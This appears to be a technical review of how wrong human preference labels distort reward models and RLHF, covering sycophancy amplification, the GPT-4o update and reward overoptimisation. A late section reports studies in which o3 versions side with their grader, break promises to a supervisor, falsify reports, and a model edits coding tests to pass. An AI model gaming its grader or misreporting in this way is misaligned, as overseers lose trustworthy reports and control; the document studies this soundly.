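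Developers probably can't fix inconsistent labelling by recruiting different people. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, and the raters didn't fall into a reliable group and an unreliable one. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items twice, which at 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. This would catch guesses and changes of mind, but not a consistent bias such as always preferring flattery.

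### What contractors report

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of replies. The instructions ask for answers that are helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm", and contractors also work on making ChatGPT less sycophantic. OpenAI is trying to correct at least one known bias through its instructions, but the report includes no measure of whether this works.

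The following week, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for having AI do their work. One said this happened "all the time", and another admitted to it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, replied that its contracts prohibit the practice, and that it invests in tools to detect misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

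Raters' use of AI could make their labels look better than they are. If many raters consult the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so they will agree more often even if they are less accurate. AI could also improve some labels, since a strong model may notice errors that a hurried person would miss. Dismissals for AI use don't show which effect is larger, or how many raters used AI without getting caught.

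A fourth contractor, who had worked for AI companies that Cox does not name, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices are wrong half the time, and picking the worst answer makes every label wrong. The contractor doubted that doing this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

Interviews like these can show how bad labels get into a dataset, but not how common such labels are, because the interviews cover only four people who chose to speak to a reporter. If ordinary raters are wrong 16% of the time, one saboteur who gets every label wrong among 100 equally productive raters raises the overall error rate by 0.84 percentage points, and one person choosing at random raises it by 0.34. The error rate would rise by five points if about 6% of the raters sabotaged every label, or if about 15% chose at random.

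## What does a wrong comparison do to a reward model?

Random labelling errors reduce a reward model's confidence in the better answer, but extra labels can make up for this. Systematic errors can make the model score the worse answer higher, and extra labels from the same source then increase its confidence in the wrong ranking. Researchers have mostly tested random errors, and their results are less reassuring than they look because of which answers the tests cover.

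### Random errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer about the Statue of Liberty 3 points above the one that credits everything to Eiffel. Another label favouring the correct answer raises the gap only slightly, because the model already gives that choice a probability of 95%. A misclick lowers the gap about 20 times as much. The gap settles where these effects balance, when the model's predicted probability equals the share of labels that favour the better answer.

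Random errors lower that share. With $p$ as the share of sound labels that favour the better answer, the earlier formula for noisy labels rearranges to

$$p_\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_\varepsilon - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Flipping a fraction ε of the labels at random multiplies the better answer's margin over 50% by 1 − 2ε, so it still wins most comparisons as long as ε is below one half. With $p$ at 0.8 and ε at 0.2, its share of wins falls from 0.8 to 0.68. The fitted reward gap is the log-odds of that share, so it falls from 1.39 to 0.75 but stays positive.

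A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that $n$ independent labels fail to give the better answer a majority:

$$P(\text{no majority for the better answer}) \le e^{-2n\left(p_\varepsilon - 1/2\right)^2}$$

The number of labels that guarantees a given reliability therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 2.8 at an error rate of 20%. For a pair on which 80% of sound labels agree:

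| Error rate | Labels favouring the better answer | Reward gap | Labels that guarantee a 99% chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 26 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 40 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 72 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 160 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 640 |
| 45% | 53% | 0.12 | 2,559 |

Nobody collects 72 labels for one pair, but a reward model pools evidence from many similar pairs, and errors increase the number of labels it needs in roughly the same way. The bound assumes that raters err independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use invented figures to show the effect of correlated errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

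The gap can change sign between answers that raters never compared with each other, because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, no directly compared pair can have a learned gap above 1.39, however bad the worse answer is. Suppose answers W, X, Y and Z have true rewards of 3, 2.4, 1.2 and 0, and raters compare W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. The gap between W and Z shrinks from 3 to 1.22. The two steps from X down to Z shrink from 1.2 to 0.67 each, for a total of 1.34. The reward model therefore ranks X above W, and more labels on the same three pairs would not correct it.

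### Systematic errors move the gap

Suppose again that 80% of sound labels favour the true answer, but that each pair now sets a plain true answer against a confident false one. If the false answer's confidence leads raters to reverse 40% of those correct choices, and they never make the opposite error, the true answer gets only 48% of the labels. The fitted gap is −0.08, so the reward model scores the false answer higher. With random errors at a rate of 40%, the true answer would still have received 56% of the labels.

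The overall error rate may not reveal this. In the example, 32% of the labels on these pairs are wrong, but if such pairs make up a tenth of the dataset and the other labels are correct, the overall error rate is only 3.2%. The same number of errors scattered at random would hardly matter, since they would reduce 80% agreement to 78%.

More data makes the problem worse. With 100 labels on such pairs, the false answer has about a 62% chance of winning the majority, so the outcome is partly luck. With 1,000 labels the chance is 89%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a general version of this result for training on labels from a biased AI judge. The expected squared error in the training gradient, the direction in which a batch of labels moves the model's parameters, is

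$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

where $B$ is the size of the judge's bias, $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance from one example to the next, and $N$ is the number of examples. Collecting more labels shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. The algebra is the same for a biased human.

A small bias usually causes only a small error in the reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving an evenly split pair from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the gap. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, in simulations of biased human behaviour, slightly wrong assumptions about people did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The effect is larger for lopsided pairs, where moving from 95% to 98% adds 0.95 to the gap. The damage from an error of either size depends on how hard developers then optimise the policy against the reward.

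### What happens when researchers flip labels

Reward models can keep most of their accuracy with nearly a third of their training labels reversed. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped random labels in four public datasets, trained four reward models on each, and found that accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. At 30%, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their peak accuracy, and the best kept 95.4%. Both exceptions involved the base version of Llama2-7B, which kept 84.9% on SafeRLHF and 78.9% on HH-RLHF.

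These percentages make reward models look better than they are, because a model that guesses still gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of that peak. A model that keeps 78.9% of its peak accuracy would be right on 55% of pairs, so it would have lost most of its advantage over guessing.

As the error rate rose, the predicted probabilities fell towards one half, consistent with the formula. On UltraFeedback this improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The average mismatch fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped, presumably because the original model was overconfident. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay the same while the gap between the scores almost vanishes.

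Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the gap by training two small reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels flipped. Flipping 10% lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, the smaller model, by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap halved at an error rate of about 16% for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma-2-2B. The formula predicts that the gap for close pairs halves at 25%, between the two measured rates. With 50% of labels flipped, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, although its scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

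The same experiments suggest that random errors can give a reward model a systematic bias. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Length is easy to detect, so a model may still learn to reward it when the labels are too noisy for it to learn anything subtler.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by the size of the reward gap. Reversing the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing those with the largest left it largely intact. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are far more damaging than errors on clear ones. But the experiment reversed *every* label in the chosen group, while a rater who can't tell two answers apart picks the worse one about half the time. The result is therefore better evidence about concentrated errors than about raters' genuine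 uncertainty, and may not contradict the earlier point that wrong labels on close calls do less harm. It is still odd that reversing the clearest preferences did so little damage.

Larger datasets seem to compensate for errors on close calls. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They proved, for a simplified model, that the quality a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, as long as developers let the policy move far enough from its starting point. The same law held when they drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Most of the errors then fall on pairs of similar quality, so this is a milder test than flipping labels regardless of how clear the choice is.

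### Shifted and random ratings

Some datasets record how much better one answer is. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on ratings from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), and corrupted the ratings in two ways. One moved a rating up or down by one level, with equal probability. The other replaced it with any of the seven levels at random. The scores are average accuracies on RewardBench:

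| Ratings corrupted | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Replacing ratings at random is less severe than flipping them because a random rating is equally likely to favour either answer. Replacing half of the ratings therefore weakens the average preference about as much as flipping a quarter of them. Converted this way, the results show accuracy falling by roughly 9 points at the equivalent of 25% flips and 12 points at the equivalent of 37.5%.

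Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that their method absorbs systematic biases. They call the one-level moves "systematic shift noise", but upward and downward moves are equally likely, so they have no overall direction. The moves also never reverse a preference, since moving a rating of +1 down by one level produces a tie. The experiment doesn't include anything like a rater biased towards long answers, who would move the rating towards the longer answer every time and could turn a slight preference for the shorter one into a preference for the longer one.

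### Errors that follow the position and errors that follow the answer

Some one-sided errors don't change the direction of the reward. Suppose a rater tends to pick the left-hand answer, and is wrong 10% of the time when the left one is better but 30% of the time when the right one is. If software randomly chooses which answer goes on the left, the better answer will be there half the time. Every pair then has an error rate of 20%, whichever answer is better, and the formula for random flips applies.

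Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove a general version of this. A reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the two answers only changes the sign of the gap between their scores. Shuffling the order of the answers therefore leaves the training loss unchanged but replaces the two error rates with their average.

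Shuffling the positions of the answers can't remove a bias that depends on their content. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work partly with the example of a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better on 80% of prompts. The average error rate is then 20%, but the errors all fall on the remaining prompts, where every label is wrong. The reward model can recognise GPT-4's style whichever side of the screen the answer was on, so it learns to reward that style. The example also violates their assumption that both error rates are below one half.

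*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases by giving each pair its own error rate, $\varepsilon_x$. The flip formula stays the same, but when a pair's error rate is above one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon_x$ is negative and the pair's reward gap changes sign. For example, a dataset with an error rate of 60% on the hardest fifth of prompts and 10% on the rest has an average rate of 20%. If 80% of sound labels favour the same response in each pair, the fitted gap is 1.05 on the easier prompts and −0.24 on the hard ones.

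Difficulty alone doesn't push an error rate above one half, since a rater who can't tell which response is better can still guess. For the rate to go higher, something has to mislead people, such as a fluent mistake in a proof that few of them can follow. Errors may well cluster on hard prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues, but their effect on the reward model depends mostly on whether they cancel out or reinforce each other.

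### What a good accuracy score can hide

When data are limited, a reward model learns some wrong lessons even from random labelling errors. Suppose only nine comparisons in a dataset involve invented quotations, and correct labels favour the response without them 80% of the time. If all nine labels are correct, there is a 2% chance that most of them favour the invented quotations. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, that chance rises to 12.5%. Across 1,000 features this rare, the model would learn about 125 wrong lessons instead of 20. These would barely lower its average accuracy, because each feature seldom appears in the test pairs.

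Accuracy also counts every pair equally, though some pairs matter far more than others in training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al.) analyses reward models that rank most answers correctly and reverse the order of the rest. A model that reverses only the best tenth of answers gets 99% of random pairs right, since it fails only when both answers come from that tenth. But it gives its highest score to the worst answer in that tenth, which is better than only 90% of the others. A model that ranks the best tenth correctly and reverses everything below gets only 19% of pairs right, but it gives its highest score to the best answer. Training pushes a policy towards the highest scores, so the first model's 1% of errors can matter more than the second model's 81%.

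Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a weaker version of this problem in practice in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true standard for judging the others. Accuracy predicted policy quality, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when it was used to train a policy with PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

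Testing a reward model on more relevant answers should help, though researchers differ on what makes an answer relevant. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's answers differ substantially from those in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues tested reward models on answers from the model they were about to train, but this did not consistently improve their predictions. The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, the most informative test pairs combined a highly ranked answer with a middle-ranked one.

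## Why can optimisation enlarge the errors in a reward model?

RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its reward, so a small error in the reward can become a large error in behaviour. If raters prefer one kind of answer 60% of the time, the policy can end up giving that kind more than 90% of the time. The multiplication raises the probability of good answers just as strongly, so optimisation can suppress random errors as thoroughly as it amplifies systematic ones.

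### The exponential tilt

The RLHF objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, has an exact solution. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the learned reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

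$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Putting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. The KL divergence on the right is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ has the highest total.

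Dividing the formula for one answer, $a$, by the formula for another, $b$, shows what an error does:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\; e^{\left(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\right)/\beta}$$

If the reward model overrates $a$ by δ, the policy's odds of writing $a$ instead of $b$ are too high by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so halving β squares the factor. An error of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.6 when β is 1, 12 when β is 0.2, and 148 when β is 0.1.

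Only the ratio of reward to β matters here. Random errors shrink the gaps between rewards, and if they halved every gap, the result would be the policy that correct labels would have produced at twice the β. A developer could then undo the damage by halving β. Lowering β does not fix an error that gives the wrong answer a higher reward, because it pushes the policy further towards that answer.

### A 60% preference for flattery

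Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 4. Raters see random pairs of these answers, and when only one answer flatters, they choose it 60% of the time. The answers are otherwise equally good. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405, and RLHF multiplies the odds of flattery by $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

For comparison, a developer could use the same labels for SFT, training the model to imitate the chosen answer from each pair. Both answers flatter in 4% of pairs. Another 32% of pairs are mixed, and raters choose the flattering answer in 60% of those, so 23.2% of the chosen answers flatter (4% + 0.6 × 32%). With enough data, SFT reproduces that rate. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if raters instead choose the honest answer in 60% of mixed pairs.

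| Share of answers that flatter | 60% of labels favour flattery | 60% of labels favour honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 20% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 23.2% | 16.8% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 27% | 14% |
| RLHF, β = 0.2 | 66% | 3.2% |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 93.5% | 0.4% |

The effect of RLHF here depends on whether more or less than half of the labels on mixed pairs are wrong. The right-hand column could come from raters who would always choose the honest answer if they were paying attention, but who make so many random slips that 40% of these labels are wrong. Even with that very high error rate, RLHF at β = 0.1 removes nearly all the flattery. In the left-hand column, 60% of the labels are wrong. This difference of 20 percentage points in label error leads to a difference of 93 points in flattery between the policies.

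Repeating the SFT step would also amplify the error, without reinforcement learning, if a developer collected new pairs from the latest model each time. One round raises flattery by about 3 points, but ten rounds would raise it to 64%. Strong optimisation applies many rounds of selection in one training run.

These calculations assume unlimited labels. When labels are scarce, a small β can turn a majority that arose by luck into a habit.

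### When agreement spreads

In practice, flattering answers vary in reward, and so do honest ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition that covers this. They considered prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

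$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}(g) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers, and $m_0$ is its average over the corrections. Agreement spreads when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. In the flattery example at β = 1, $m_1$ is 1.5, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 1.1, which gives the rise of 7 points from 20% to 27%.

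Shapira and colleagues note that $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, and conclude that this effectively eliminates the problem. Their conclusion holds only under light optimisation. If one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers is flattering and β is 0.05, the same 60% preference multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 3,325, so 77% of the policy's answers are flattering.

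Under light optimisation the condition simplifies, and agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Under strong optimisation the average can be a poor guide, because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives far more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Corrections then score nearly a full point higher on average. Starting from 20% agreement, training at β = 1 cuts it to 10%, in line with the averages. Training at β = 0.2 raises it to 98%, because the policy now mostly produces the rare agreeing answers that score 3.

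To connect the reward to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left(\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer from the starting model, $y_0$ is a correction, and $P$ is the probability that raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_0$. The statistic is the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and labels are unlimited, it equals the gap in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections. Only pairs with one answer of each kind count, so a developer can't learn about this bias from comparisons between honest answers, however many there are.

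The win rate on mixed pairs isn't a reliable substitute for the statistic. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs, but the answers that rarely win pull the average log-odds down to −0.09, so light optimisation makes the policy agree less often.

### Evidence from public reward models

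To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user disputes the model's first answer and asks whether the model is sure. For each prompt they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections.

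On most prompts the reward favoured the truth, so optimisation should make the policy more honest on those prompts. But a policy that gives in on a third of such questions is not much use as an adviser, and a developer who looked only at the overall average could easily miss this failure.

They then tested whether the reward gap predicted what optimisation would do. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This changes the share of agreeing answers by

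$$N\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking matters, so a small error can do as much harm as a large one. If flattery were the only thing that affected the score, however slightly, the best of 16 answers would flatter 97% of the time in the earlier example. Other differences between answers dilute the effect in practice.

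As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where endorsements had scored higher and fell on the others, so the sign of the gap predicted the direction of change. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this result, because the researchers measured the gap on answers written for that purpose and then tested ordinary answers from a different model. They also found that a PPO-trained model was more sycophantic overall than its SFT counterpart, although two checkpoints can't show that reward gaps caused the difference.

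The experiments start from finished reward models and include no human labels on these prompts, so only the theory supports the step from biased raters to a biased reward. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can fit any preferences, and training that reaches $\pi^*$ exactly. Shapira and colleagues give a bound for a reward model that fits imperfectly, but it is quite loose. If preference probabilities stay between 10% and 90%, an average error of 4 percentage points on mixed pairs is enough to remove the guarantee that a 60% preference for agreement will show up in the reward.

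### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The later post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, identified that feedback as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had added a reward based on these ratings, and this and other changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

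A modest change in the weights given to the rewards can have this effect. In an invented example, the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.2 lower than honest ones, and the thumbs reward scores them 0.4 higher. Suppose β is 0.1 and 20% of the policy's answers are flattering before optimisation. Optimising against the primary reward alone reduces that share to 3%. If the developer instead averages the two rewards, flattering answers score 0.1 higher than honest ones and their share rises to 40%, even though neither reward model has become less accurate.

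*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations did not catch the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had asked testers to look at tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some felt that the model was slightly "off". In A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, people liked the update, and this persuaded the company to release it. The A/B tests could hardly have been an independent check, because they measured user approval, which was close to what the new reward had trained the model to win.

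Whether this is a labelling error depends on what the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were meant to measure. A thumbs-up for flattery is probably an accurate record of whether the user liked the answer. But OpenAI used it as a sign that the answer was good, and for that purpose it is wrong in a consistent direction, which makes it a systematic error. OpenAI made the mistakes when it chose the signal, set its weight and discounted the testers' doubts, and no rater broke any instructions.

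Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. Users who give thumbs ratings judge answers to their own prompts, whereas contractors usually judge answers to someone else's. The update is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it, since OpenAI changed several things at once.

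### Overoptimisation with perfect labels

Strong optimisation can lower quality even when every label is correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) demonstrated this with a design that other researchers have since reused. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project replaced human judges, who would have cost too much to use throughout training. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

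As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ reflects how much the policy gains at first, and $b$ how quickly optimising against the proxy erodes those gains. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times that at the peak. For PPO, the gains vanish at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so optimisation can continue further past the peak before they are lost. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for values up to 60,000.

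Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

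Their explanation of the peak separates two kinds of error in a reward. One is independent noise. If the proxy score equals true quality plus noise, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true quality. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. Noise like this wastes effort but never makes further optimisation harmful, however far it goes.

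Answer quality declines under optimisation only if the reward model's score stops tracking quality at the extremes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to poor coverage, as the policy moves to answers unlike any the reward model trained on. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the training pairs, the policy may keep lengthening its answers after this stops improving them, even though every label was correct.

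Labelling errors add to this problem. The gold model's labels matched its own scores perfectly, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If raters share a bias, even a reward that fits their choices perfectly is a flawed target, and true quality presumably peaks before a gold curve based on their judgements does.

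*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods such as DPO, where quality also rises and then falls, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture from the online RLHF Book, describes how developers see the training reward keep climbing and the run appear healthy while scores on other tests peak and decline. The answers often become wordy and confident without being more helpful.

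The most recent large rerun of the gold and proxy design is the 2026 experiment by Aouad and colleagues, who also asked how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to move. In their simplified model, where the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, no method can gain more than

$$s\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $q$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. While $K$ is the smaller term, moving further can bring real improvement. Once it passes the logarithm, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further movement risks raising only the proxy score. The safe distance grows very slowly with data. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would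 raise it by about 40%.

This pattern of growth held with noisy labels, even though they disagreed with the gold model's ranking on 33.6% of pairs. The fit was a little looser, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that the noise needs more comparisons to average out. This agrees with the right-hand column of the flattery table, where noise that preserves the true order slows progress without reversing it. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from the starting model, up to 8,192 per prompt, and did not train a policy, so the result applies to best-of-N and the idealised tilt but not yet to PPO.

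### Learning to please the grader

Gao and colleagues also warned that a capable enough model might deliberately manipulate its reward, which could make their curves useless as a guide. Their own models were not capable enough to do this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take a first step towards such manipulation by acting on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

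When developers and the grader want the same thing, a model that follows the developers' wishes behaves the same as one that follows the grader. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it. If the two copies then wrote code in different styles, the style each used showed whose preference the model followed.

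Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the leadership, users or a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts between two other parties. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the trend towards the grader was small or mixed.

The researchers also applied the method to honesty. In one task the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then can finish the job only by using it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

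| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by editing them shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

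Under the exponential tilt, a policy exploits a fault in the reward because answers that exploited it earned high scores. Training could enlarge an error in a different way if the policy reasoned about its grader. The policy could then exploit a fault that never came up in training, as long as it suspected that the fault existed. In that case, correcting the known errors in a dataset would do less to protect the finished model.

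The evidence is indirect for human preference data, because the documents described an automated code grader of the kind used in RLVR, not human raters or a reward model trained on their choices. All the results across stages of training also come from one run of one model. The fine-tuning might have changed the models in unintended ways too, although this would explain the trend only if it affected late versions more than early ones.

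## Does RLHF suffer more than supervised fine-tuning when labels are bad?

Random labelling errors reduce the quality of preference training only slightly at first, but quality falls quickly as the error rate nears 50%. Systematic errors can make preference training fail where SFT still works, at least in the closest comparison of the two methods so far. Nobody appears to have trained the same model on demonstrations and on preference comparisons with matched error rates, so it is still unknown which method loses more quality per wrong label.

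### Random errors in the comparisons

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, by Google researchers, was an early attempt to plot a policy's quality against the error rate in its preference labels. The researchers fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts or continue a dialogue, had it write eight answers to each prompt, and paired them up. An 11-billion-parameter reward model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of these choices, then used the full set to train the model with DPO. The same reward model compared the DPO-trained model's answers with those of the SFT model.

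Win rate fell steeply, by 20 to 30 points for each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels, only at error rates above 40%. Below 30%, the same increase lowered it by less than 10 points. DPO kept helping until the error rate reached somewhere between 45% and 50%.

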